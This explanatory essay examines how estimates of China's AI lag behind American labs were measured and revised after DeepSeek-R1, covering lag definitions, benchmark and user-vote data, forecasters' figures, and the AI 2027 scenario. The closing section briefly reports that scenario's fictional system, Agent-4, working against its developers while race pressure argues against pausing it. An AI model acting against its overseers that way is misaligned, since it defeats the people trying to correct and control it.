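# How forecasters and scenario authors revised their estimates of China's AI lag after DeepSeek

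## What "months behind" means and how it can be measured

Since 2023 the most capable AI models in the world have come from American companies. The lag is how far the best Chinese AI trails the best American AI in time, which observers usually state in months. Forecasters, government evaluators, policy analysts and writers of scenarios about advanced AI all use such figures, but they do not all measure the same thing. For one pair of models from the winter of 2024–25, defensible estimates of the lag range from about one month to more than four, and higher still if they include the time a model spent inside the company before release.

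The pair is o1, from the American company OpenAI, and R1, from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou research company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and its announcement described the model's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" (DeepSeek, 2025).

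In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explained how they trained the model of that name. They started from an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3, and applied reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, simple rules checked which were right, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. In a first version trained only this way, accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among its reasons, but four months later DeepSeek published a working training method.

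R1 made people reconsider how far behind China was because it came soon after OpenAI's o1, was much cheaper to use, and was an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI found that no Chinese model surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024, 14 months later. The gap between o1 and R1 was much shorter. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* listed R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $2.19 per million output tokens, about a twenty-seventh of o1's $15 and $60. According to IBM's *DeepSeek*, an explainer on the company, the combination of low price and high performance brought R1 into mainstream technology and financial news within days.

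DeepSeek judged R1 to be "on par" with o1 based on its own tests. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article from the time, counted R1 ahead on 5 of the 11 benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models) in those tests. That is a close result, but every estimate of the lag depends on someone's decision about which two models to treat as equals.

### Where the count starts

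The release-date lag is the time between the public release of an American model and that of a Chinese model judged comparable. Both dates are public, but the lag depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for the full o1, is dated 5 December 2024. R1 came 46 days later, about a month and a half. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, an early version of the same model, on 12 September. Measured from that release, the lag was 130 days, a little over four months.

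DeepSeek also released a preview, R1-lite-preview, which Verdict dated to November 2024. *Reasoning Revealed*, another newsletter article, described it as comparable to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks. The lag between the two previews' release dates was about two months.

A benchmark-parity lag is the time since the American frontier (the most capable American models at a given date) first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The lag depends on the test. On AIME 2024, Guo and colleagues reported 79.8 per cent for R1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1-preview, gave 44.6 for o1-preview and 74.4 for the full o1, so R1 trailed neither model on this exam. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5, o1-preview 73.3 and o1 77.3. R1 had not yet matched o1-preview, released in September,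 so the lag on this test was at least 130 days. Each company tested its own models under its own settings, so differences of two or three points are not very reliable.

Measurement groups combine many benchmarks to avoid relying on a single test. Epoch AI fits benchmark results to a single capability scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines benchmarks from five domains to compare the best publicly released American and Chinese models. The results still depend on which benchmarks are chosen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Open-weight models are often used as a proxy for Chinese ones because nearly all the leading Chinese models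 are open-weight. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

Both of these lags leave out anything a company has built but not released. The internal lag starts when a capability first exists inside a lab. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released only a preview of o1 but published test scores for the full model, which it said it was still working to make easy to use. A version of the full o1 therefore existed at least 130 days before R1 came out. How much earlier OpenAI first had a model as capable as R1 is unknown. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) judged the true gap to be wider than release dates suggest because of such unreleased models.

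The Chinese company also holds its models for a while before release, and a fair count allows for that:

internal lag = release-date lag + time the American lab held its model − time the Chinese lab held its model

If both labs wait equally long before releasing a model, the internal lag and the release-date lag are the same. The internal lag is longer only by the extra time the American lab waits, for instance for more safety testing. The waiting times for R1 and o1 are not public.

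### Looking back and looking ahead

All the counts so far are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking lag. A backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while a forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. People who say "months behind" without specifying usually mean the backward-looking lag, which they can measure from past results. The forward-looking lag is a forecast and depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research.

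With hindsight it is possible to fill in the forecast for January 2025. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, o1 has an ECI of 142.7 and R1 an ECI of 139.7. DeepSeek's update of R1 on 28 May 2025 came within a point of o1, and on 25 July a model in the Qwen3 series, from the Chinese company Alibaba, became the first Chinese one to pass it. The forward-looking lag on the day of R1's release therefore turned out to be between four and six months, longer than any of the backward-looking release-date counts except the one from o1-preview. (scaling01 starts the forward count at the leader's release date instead of the present day, which would add about another month here.)

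If both sides improve at a steady pace, the two lags have a simple relation. Call the difference in scores at one moment the score gap. Then:

backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the leader's speed

forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the follower's speed

A lag in months can mean the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, or the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only when leader and follower improve equally fast. If the follower improves more slowly, the second is longer.

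Scenario authors care about the lag because it determines how long the leading company could slow down to work on safety before a rival overtook it. If a company with a three-month lead stops for six months to examine its models, it will be behind for the last three. The relevant lag is the hardest to measure because it is forward-looking and internal.

### Models arrive in steps

Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the publicly visible frontier advances in jumps. A Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. Its score usually falls between those of two American models, and an analyst has to decide how to convert that into a lag in months. The invented figures below show the options.

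| Date | New American model | New Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 100 | |
| 1 May | 110 | |
| 1 June | | 103 |
| 1 September | 120 | |
| 1 October | | 113 |

On 1 October the best Chinese model scores 113. An analyst can match it to the next stronger American model, which scores 120 and is a month old. This gives a lag of one month, which is too low because the Chinese model has not reached 120. Matching it to the next weaker American model, which scores 110, gives five months. That overstates the lag, since the Chinese model is better than 110. The lag that smooth progress would have produced lies between the two estimates.

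The remaining option is to draw a trend line through each country's models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. Here both lines rise by 2.5 points a month. The American line reaches 113 points 1.2 months after 1 May, and the Chinese line reaches 113 on 1 October, so the lag is 3.8 months.

The steps also make the lag change abruptly. On 30 September the best Chinese model is still the one with 103 points, and by the next-weaker rule it is nine months behind. A day later the lag is five months, though Chinese AI research did not advance by four months overnight. This is a reason to distrust any lag computed on the day of an impressive release, and to average over many days, as Epoch AI does in comparing the two countries.

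R1 has a wide bracket on the ECI, scoring above o1-mini (136.6) and o1-preview (135.8) but below the full o1. Epoch dates o1 to 17 December 2024, twelve days after its system card. That date fits the name of the version DeepSeek compared with R1, "o1-1217". Epoch's trend line for the best reasoning models, all of them American, reaches R1's score in mid-November.

| R1's lag counted from | Starting date | Lag on 20 January 2025 |
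|---|---|---|
| o1, as Epoch AI dates it (next stronger model) | 17 December 2024 | 34 days (1.1 months) |
| o1, by its system card | 5 December 2024 | 46 days (1.5 months) |
| the American trend line at R1's score | about 14 November 2024 | 67 days (2.2 months) |
| o1-preview and o1-mini (next weaker models) | 12 September 2024 | 130 days (4.3 months) |
| a full o1 inside OpenAI | unknown, 12 September 2024 at the latest | at least 130 days |

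The trend-line figure looks like a sensible compromise, and scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether a lag is growing or shrinking. But the ECI is an estimate, and Epoch's 90 per cent interval for R1 runs from 137.3 to 140.8. The trend line passed those scores on about 12 September and 12 December, so uncertainty about R1's score alone puts the lag anywhere from 1.3 to 4.3 months, almost the whole bracket. The line also depends on models up to June 2026, so nobody could have drawn it in January 2025.

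A trend line can also hide a change of pace, as scaling01 concedes, and reasoning models brought such a change. Epoch fits a separate, slower line to the best non-reasoning models, which puts the frontier at about 135 when R1 appeared. Anyone who compared R1 with an extension of that older trend would have concluded that DeepSeek was about nine months ahead of the United States.

Matching to single models also goes wrong when the frontier hardly moves for a long time. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the ECI, and the first American model to beat it by more than a point, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, came out in April 2024. A Chinese model that matched GPT-4 in May 2024 was therefore 14 months behind by the next-weaker rule and about one month behind by the next-stronger rule. Both numbers are correct. The 14 months measure how long China took to do what OpenAI had done in March 2023, but OpenAI and its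 American rivals made little visible progress for most of that time.

Analysts must also decide when two scores count as equal. When Epoch AI compares the two countries, it treats models within one ECI point as level. It used a looser test in a comparison of open-weight and closed models from January to May 2026, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag under that test was four months. On the same data, the lag was six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

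### Why a score gap is not a length of time

News reports often give the gap between two models' scores at one moment, in per cent or points. Converting that gap into months requires a rate of progress, which varies between tests and over time.

The amount of time that a given score gap represents differs greatly between tests, as OpenAI's o1 models show. OpenAI released the preview and the full version 84 days apart. In the scores it had published in September, the full version was 29.8 percentage points better on AIME and 4 points better on GPQA Diamond. If those differences represent 84 days of progress, a six-point gap equals 17 days on AIME and 126 days on GPQA. The arithmetic is crude, because OpenAI already had both models by September, but no refinement would make six points represent the same amount of time on both tests. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so once the leader answers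 nearly everything correctly, the follower's score will approach the leader's even if the real distance between them is growing.

Even on a scale with no ceiling, such as the ECI, converting a gap in points into months requires a rate of progress. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. R1 was 3 points below o1, which is two and a half months of progress at the faster rate and almost six at the slower one. In January 2025, with only two rounds of reasoning models released, it was far from clear which rate applied.

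Even when the rate of progress is known, converting points to months does not reproduce the measured lag. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 7 points and three months. For the first five months of 2026 it found a gap of 8 points, and a lag of four months by its looser test or six by its stricter one. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take almost seven months, which is closer to the stricter result. Epoch compared the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

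## Estimates before DeepSeek-R1 and the first revisions, 2024 to June 2025

Before R1, people who doubted that China could compete in advanced AI rarely said how many months behind it was. They wrote about chips, censorship and whether the Chinese Communist Party wanted such AI. In the five months after R1, company heads, think tanks, a security firm and a White House adviser all gave figures for the gap. Only the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee gave an old figure as well as a new one, so the other figures may not be revisions.

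### Years ahead, if the secrets held

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting an investment firm, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought American companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the intellectual work of a skilled person, by about 2027, and superintelligence soon afterwards. In the essay on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he hoped the United States and its allies would have "a healthy lead, say 2 years" by then.

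The two-year lead was a goal. Aschenbrenner thought that a developer might have to pause for six months at the most dangerous stage to make sure its systems were safe, and that nobody would dare to do so with only a two-month lead. He cared about the future lag between developers' internal systems, because the decisive systems might never go on sale.

He was less precise about where China stood in 2024, rating the best Chinese models as level with those of second-tier American labs at most. In a footnote he observed that Yi-Large, a model from Lee's company 01.AI, had reached GPT-4's class in user ratings more than a year after GPT-4 came out. This lag, measured by release dates, fits the 14 months that Epoch AI later found.

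He expected the gap to grow from there. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, he reasoned that many companies had fairly good models because AI researchers had until recently published everything, but the leading labs had now stopped. Those labs were also running out of internet text to train on, and were trying to get past this "data wall" with reinforcement learning and machine-written training data. A Chinese lab that did not learn their solution would be stuck. Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs would by default be "years ahead", an advantage worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

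This forecast depended on the labs keeping their methods secret, and he expected them to fail. He thought that with their 2024 security, they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that China could then compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States. The essays therefore forecast a US lead of years if security is good and something near parity if it isn't. Both forecasts supported his main demand that the labs and the government treat AI research as a national secret.

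OpenAI's o1 came from the kind of reinforcement learning Aschenbrenner had in mind, but the lead of years he had described did not appear. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months after o1-preview. It is hard to say which part of his reasoning failed, because DeepSeek could have benefited from leaks or worked out the method alone. Aschenbrenner had written that someone could explain an algorithmic recipe in a one-hour call, to show how little a spy would need to steal. But a good lab may also discover such a short recipe independently, and the one Guo and colleagues published for R1 was simple.

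### Sceptics on the forums

Many people who work on AI safety post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Several writers there argued that there was no race with China, and that American companies therefore could not use one as an excuse to hurry.

In *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist*, Eva_B (2023) argued that export controls and censorship would hold back Chinese AI. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, and Chinese firms could not make such chips themselves. Eva_B also argued that the Communist Party would not tolerate powerful language models, because nobody can guarantee that one will never mention the Tiananmen Square massacre. Eva_B expected Chinese companies either to keep releasing weak models or to release a strong one that the government would then shut down.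 In a footnote, Eva_B wrote that the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the export rules, would be adequate for models about the size of GPT-3 but would not let China train models much larger than those of 2023.

Some readers objected at the time. One pointed out that China had built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers and could make up in quantity what its chips lacked in quality. That reader still agreed that the United States would win easily if both countries raced.

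In *China-AI forecasts*, Barnard (2024) thought it very unlikely that China would seriously challenge American and allied firms without major political reforms. He thought China probably needed the rule of law, though not necessarily democracy.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern came closest to stating a lag. He wrote that Chinese science was very good at following up a clear target but bad at daring leaps, and that nobody in China was spending heavily on an AI race because people felt a "quiet confidence" that the country could catch up "a few years later". He was relying on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had described a trip to China on his podcast. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower* checked the transcript and found that Hsu had instead reported quiet confidence that China would *not* fall far behind on AGI,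 and had mentioned national plans for data centres and domestic chips.

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and one of its members said that China was racing towards AGI. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that he had found no evidence for the member's claim in the commission's 793-page report.

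Some people in these circles were less dismissive. In May 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* The 136 people who answered gave it an 83 per cent chance, and the question resolved as yes on 28 May 2024, eight months before R1. But a frontier lab can still be a year behind, and none of these writers gave a lag in months that R1 could contradict.

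### What OpenAI told American officials

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence services, said at a conference in June 2025 that her team had spoken to senior officials before the company released its first reasoning model (The Washington Times, 2025). She said the team told the officials, some of whom were at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition.

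This estimate was a forecast of the lag behind an internal model that OpenAI had not yet released. It was a good forecast, since R1 arrived 130 days after o1-preview, and the newspaper counted five months from the briefing. By the strictest measure, OpenAI overestimated its lead, because DeepSeek released a preview only two months after o1-preview.

Mulligan said her colleagues at OpenAI had not expected a Chinese lab to be the first to reproduce their reasoning breakthrough. The estimate had covered all competitors, and OpenAI's staff had apparently assumed that the nearest ones were American. They would presumably have estimated a longer lag for China alone.

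Mulligan's account warrants caution because she gave it after R1 had made the forecast look good. Her job is also to build closer ties between OpenAI and the government, and a Chinese rival close behind the company is an argument for those ties.

### Amodei compares training dates

About a week after R1 came out, Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones "7-10 months older". Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and DeepSeek, and he had argued for stricter export controls a few weeks earlier. He gave no earlier figure, so this one was not a revision.

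Amodei's estimate also compares Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, not with R1 itself. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 about two months before, in November and December, so the difference is seven to ten months. Because this is the time between training dates, it is closer to an internal lag than to a release-date lag. The two models were released about six months apart, in June and late December 2024.

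Amodei added that Sonnet was still notably better in many tests, so V3 had not yet caught up with the model he compared it with. By his own figures, the true lag could be a good deal longer. He guessed that V3 was behind the American models by a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that a model as good as V3 would take half as much computing power to train as they did. He also guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year, or twofold in six months. On these assumptions, American labs could have trained a model like V3 up to six months before they trained Sonnet, which would add up to six months to the lag, or less if their budgets were also growing.

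*Anthropic CEO*, a post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, raised an objection from the other side. It pointed out that Anthropic had updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and argued that the version Amodei found so much better at coding was the newer one. Anthropic released that update on 22 October 2024, two months before V3. If V3 matched the first Sonnet and trailed only the second, its release-date lag was between two and six months. The estimate depends on which version Amodei tested, and he did not say.

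Amodei agreed that R1 essentially reproduced o1, at a similar scale and with similar results, but thought this proved little about DeepSeek's position. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was spending little on it, and raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains. Anyone with a good ordinary model could therefore make a good reasoning model cheaply. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end as companies raised their spending on this stage to hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

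This is the strongest argument against reading R1's short lag as China's lag, and it implies a testable prediction that the gap in reasoning models should widen as training runs grow. It also supported his case for the chip controls, which would look pointless if DeepSeek had matched the frontier with few chips. He argued that V3's low cost was roughly what the ordinary trend predicted, and that DeepSeek was not short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the large American companies had. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many.

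The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* soon cited "experts" who estimated that Chinese AI lagged "only 7-10 months" behind. If the numbers came from Amodei, his comparison of two models' training dates had become an estimate of the lag between two countries. The article used the numbers to show how fragile the American lead was, though Amodei had used them to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

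### One changed number, and one ceiling

Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, gave the clearest revision in a March 2025 interview with Reuters, carried by The News International. He said China had previously been six to nine months behind "in everything" but was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some areas, such as infrastructure software engineering.

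Lee's reason was that DeepSeek had found its own way to train a model to reason step by step. He also thought that American chip restrictions had caused short-term trouble but forced Chinese firms to become more efficient. He did not say what start and end points he used to measure the lag. His new figure of three months applies only to some technologies, so it is not directly comparable with his old figure of six to nine months, which he was recalling after the event. Lee also stood to gain if customers thought highly of Chinese models, because his company 01.AI was turning from building its own large models to selling software that helps businesses use existing ones.

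In the same month, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a paper on DeepSeek. Lim (2025) reported in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.* that Allen wrote the gap had narrowed significantly. He thought it "unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two", even with very aggressive export controls.

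Allen's figure of one or two years is a ceiling on the lead that American policy could secure in future, not an estimate of China's lag in March 2025. Aschenbrenner had wanted two years as a safety margin, and Allen thought that was about the most anyone could get.

Allen thought DeepSeek's technical innovations were real, and that some were new even to American labs. Chips also got past the export controls. CSIS alleged that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC more than two million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon from which a processor is built. Allen still favoured the controls. An achievable lead of a year or two is convenient for that position because it is large enough to be worth defending but small enough to be at risk.

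### From user votes to months

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published on 8 May 2025 by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about security threats, put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones. It is the only estimate from these months that rests on a published data series, so other people can check it.

The data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

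expected share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

In January 2024 the best American model was rated 125 points above the best Chinese model, which means it should have won about 67 per cent of the votes between them. In January 2025 the gap was 24 points, and the expected share was about 53 per cent.

Recorded Future listed the top model from each country for every month from January 2024 to March 2025. It reported a lag of three to six months, except in May 2024 and January 2025, when the lag fell below three months. Measuring benchmark-parity lag in whole months, with user votes as the benchmark, gives the same pattern from May 2024 on.

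| Month | Best Chinese model (rating) | First American model rated as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Yi-Large (1238) | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (1253) | 2 months |
| November 2024 | Yi-Lightning (1287) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (1289) | 6 months |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (1315) | an updated GPT-4o, August 2024 (1316) | 4 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (1357) | an experimental Gemini, November 2024 (1365) | 2 months |
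| March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (1362) | an experimental Gemini, November 2024 (1365) | 4 months |

R1's two-month lag depends on a two-point difference in ratings. In September 2024 o1-preview had a rating of 1355, two points below R1's, so the lag is counted from a Google model from November instead. With a two-point gap, voters should prefer R1 50.3 per cent of the time. Treating the two models as tied would make the lag four months. Ratings also change as votes come in, and o1-preview's fell by 19 points between September and October.

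Recorded Future's analysts seem to have mixed the two readings. They wrote that R1 cut the gap to under three months by matching o1, "initially released in September 2024", which was more than four months before R1. In a price comparison, they dated o1 to 17 December and counted a lag of 34 days. The report therefore implies three different lags for R1, of about one, two and four months.

They also wrote that the lag was shortening. The gap in rating points shrank from 125 in January 2024 to 49 in March 2025, but the lag in months showed no steady trend. It peaked in November, fell when R1 appeared, and then grew by one month each month for as long as no Chinese model beat R1. On this evidence, R1 was a larger step than usual, but the lag stayed within its earlier range. The series gives Lee some support. The lag was five to six months in the autumn of 2024, close to the lower end of his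 old figure, and two to four months in early 2025, around his new one.

User votes would tend to understate the lag, because people vote on answers to their own questions, many of which are easy for any good model. Amodei criticized V3 on real-world programming, where he saw a much wider gap.

### Equal models, unequal computing power

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, wrote that China would likely match American model capabilities within the year. His forecast, which concerns released models and benchmark scores, first appeared in the China newsletter ChinaTalk on 29 April and then in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

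Heim did not take this as a sign that the export controls had failed. He compared AI chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot make many of them or try out new ones. Even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train their best models. China could likewise set aside enough to train a few such models, but its smaller total would mean fewer labs at the frontier, fewer experiments and fewer users served.

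He put the American advantage in total compute at roughly ten to one, although the shares in his chart, 77 and 12 per cent, give a ratio nearer six to one. He argued that if AI systems become something like virtual employees, that ratio limits how many each country can put to work. He called a narrow gap on benchmarks "neither permanent nor strategically decisive", and thought the controls might have more effect once training needed hundreds of thousands of chips. China might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

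Amodei and Heim both defended export controls. Amodei said that China had not drawn level, so the controls could still work, while Heim said that it soon would and that people should judge the controls by something else. Under Heim's argument, a shrinking lag wouldn't count against the controls, which is a reason to look at the argument critically. His point about total compute holds whatever one thinks of the controls, though. It also changes what a policymaker can learn from a lag in months, because two countries can have equally good models while one of them runs six or ten times as many copies.

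In June 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. This matches Recorded Future's range, but Sacks gave no method and did not say which kind of lag he meant. He was arguing against heavy regulation of American AI and tight limits on chip exports, which he thought would hand the market to China. A close race supported that argument, as it did Amodei's argument for tighter export limits.

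By then, people who disagreed about policy agreed that China's AI lag was several months. *AI 2027*, published in April, also put the lag within that range.

### The dispute over failed predictions

In 2025 a LessWrong user accused the forum's best-known writers of being wrong about China and refusing to admit it. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* listed what the user considered bad predictions by Eva_B, Lovely, Barnard (whom the post did not name), Connor Leahy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz and others. The user saw a pattern of underestimating China's technical ability and its interest in AI, and wrote that a community proud of updating on evidence had published no post-mortems.

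Two of the accused replied. Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, had said on a podcast that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. He answered that this was true when he said it, because only American companies were driving the race then, and that others had joined two years later. He compared the charge to using the 2008 recession to blame someone who had said in 2006 that there was no recession. He agreed that the world was now in a worse state and said his later interviews reflected that.

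The comparison is only partly valid, because "no recession now" describes the present, whereas a statement about risk is partly about the future. One commenter who disliked the poster's tone still concluded that Leahy's prediction had turned out wrong. The poster kept asking Leahy whether he had updated his view. Other users downvoted those messages, and one pointed out that Leahy obviously had.

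Lovely denied having made a prediction. He had written that the evidence for a Chinese race to AGI was missing, and had said explicitly that he was not claiming there was no such race. He defended part of Gwern's account, since V3 and R1 had followed the frontier without advancing it. But he conceded that another part, the claim that nobody in China was interested or investing, did not hold up so well, and wrote that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI.

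When the poster asked what evidence would change Lovely's mind, Lovely said a government would have to concentrate large amounts of computing power in a national project, as China's government does in *AI 2027*. The poster rejected this, saying that China had "obviously caught up" and that whether anyone called that a race was semantics.

Other commenters thought the main predictions had been right. They said that China lacked computing power, that its government valued control, and that everyone had expected it to follow quickly. One of them asked whether anyone had suggested that China could not do so.

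Eva_B had come close to doing so, and the accusation is strongest here. Chinese companies did not keep releasing only weak models, and the government did not shut DeepSeek down for releasing a strong one. Recorded Future counted at least 72 Chinese local governments that had used DeepSeek's models. The warning about the H800 also looks wrong in hindsight, since Heim credited that chip and its sister model, the A800, with enabling DeepSeek's rise. Barnard's forecast is different because it concerned a race to AI that transforms the economy, which nobody had won or lost by mid-2025.

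The poster made the opposite mistake and overestimated China's progress. Most estimates from these months put China three to ten months behind, and Heim expected parity only later in the year. In other comments the poster went further and said that China was "now in the lead". Neither side had stated a lag in months before R1, so a new model could not settle their disagreement, and they ended up arguing about what "racing" and "caught up" mean.

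### Who changed a number

The table lists each speaker's earlier and later figures and what the speaker stood to gain. A dash means the speaker gave no figure.

| Speaker | Before R1 | After R1 | What the figure counts | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 2 years hoped for | – | internal lag at a future date | wanted stricter security at AI labs |
| Mulligan, OpenAI, June 2025 | 4–6 months, from memory | – | forward-looking lead over all competitors | builds OpenAI's ties with government |
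| Lee, March 2025 | 6–9 months, from memory | about 3 months in some areas | unspecified | sells software for using existing models |
| Amodei, January 2025 | – | 7–10 months | time between training dates, V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | heads a competitor; wants export controls |
| Allen, CSIS, March 2025 | – | 1–2 years at most | the largest lead policy can secure | favours export controls |
| Heim, RAND, April 2025 | – | none by the end of 2025 | forecast for benchmark scores | defends export controls |
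| Recorded Future, May 2025 | – | 3–6 months | benchmark-parity lag in user votes | sells threat intelligence |
| Sacks, June 2025 | – | 3–6 months | unspecified | wanted lighter regulation and freer chip exports |

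## AI 2027 puts China six months behind, April to mid-2025

On 3 April 2025, ten weeks after R1, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of how AI might surpass human beings. The scenario runs month by month, mostly through 2026 and 2027. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later.

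AI 2027 calls the leading American developer OpenBrain and the leading Chinese one DeepCent, to avoid singling out real companies. In the scenario's mid-2026, DeepCent is "about six months behind the best OpenBrain models". OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it, so DeepCent's lag is about the same as a typical American rival's.

### Why six months and not one

AI 2027 estimates a longer lag than the month and a half between the releases of o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and explains why in a footnote. It accepts that R1 was competitive with o1 but argues that the true gap was wider than a month. OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months, so it presumably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

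This is a good argument, and the scores OpenAI published for the full o1 in September 2024 strengthen it because they show that such a model existed. But it implies a lag of perhaps four or five months, still less than six, and any time DeepSeek held R1 before releasing it makes the internal lag shorter still.

The six-month lag is between companies' internal models. *Security Forecast*, a supplement by scenario co-author Dean (2025), put China about six months behind the internal American frontier until early 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a few months often pass between a company's internal results and a release. If OpenBrain waits three months and DeepCent releases its models at once, the public sees a lag of only three months. That is within the three-to-six-month range that Recorded Future reported a few weeks later, based on user votes.

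*AI 2027* attributes the lag to a shortage of chips and a lack of government support. In its scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, equivalent to three million Nvidia H100 chips and twice what it had a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, 450,000 are smuggled, 800,000 are made by Huawei and 250,000 are legally imported. *AI 2027* does not show how it gets from this share of compute to a six-month lag, so the lag is best read as a judgement. It was a reasonable one, since David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

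### The lag on the way to two endings

In the scenario, China's leader commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026. Chinese companies start sharing their methods, and by the end of the year they share models and data centres too. Almost half of China's AI compute goes to a collective led by DeepCent, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to a single site. China still falls behind on algorithms, because its weaker models help its researchers less.

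In AI 2027, China's intelligence services steal the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's unreleased Agent-2 in February 2027. The theft briefly removes most of the lag, since both sides now have the same model. But China's DeepCent needs time to get Agent-2 running efficiently, and it has half of OpenBrain's compute. By March, OpenBrain has used its own copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3, which programs better than any human.

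AI 2027 puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027 and advancing at half its pace, mainly because it lacks chips. China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, while American companies have 70 per cent, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent. China has also just lost its last spy at OpenBrain, and the scenario projects that the gap will grow.

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the team's opponents object that DeepCent is only two months behind. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that nobody would dare to pause for safety with a lead that small. *AI 2027* has one ending in which OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, as he predicted, and another in which it pauses.

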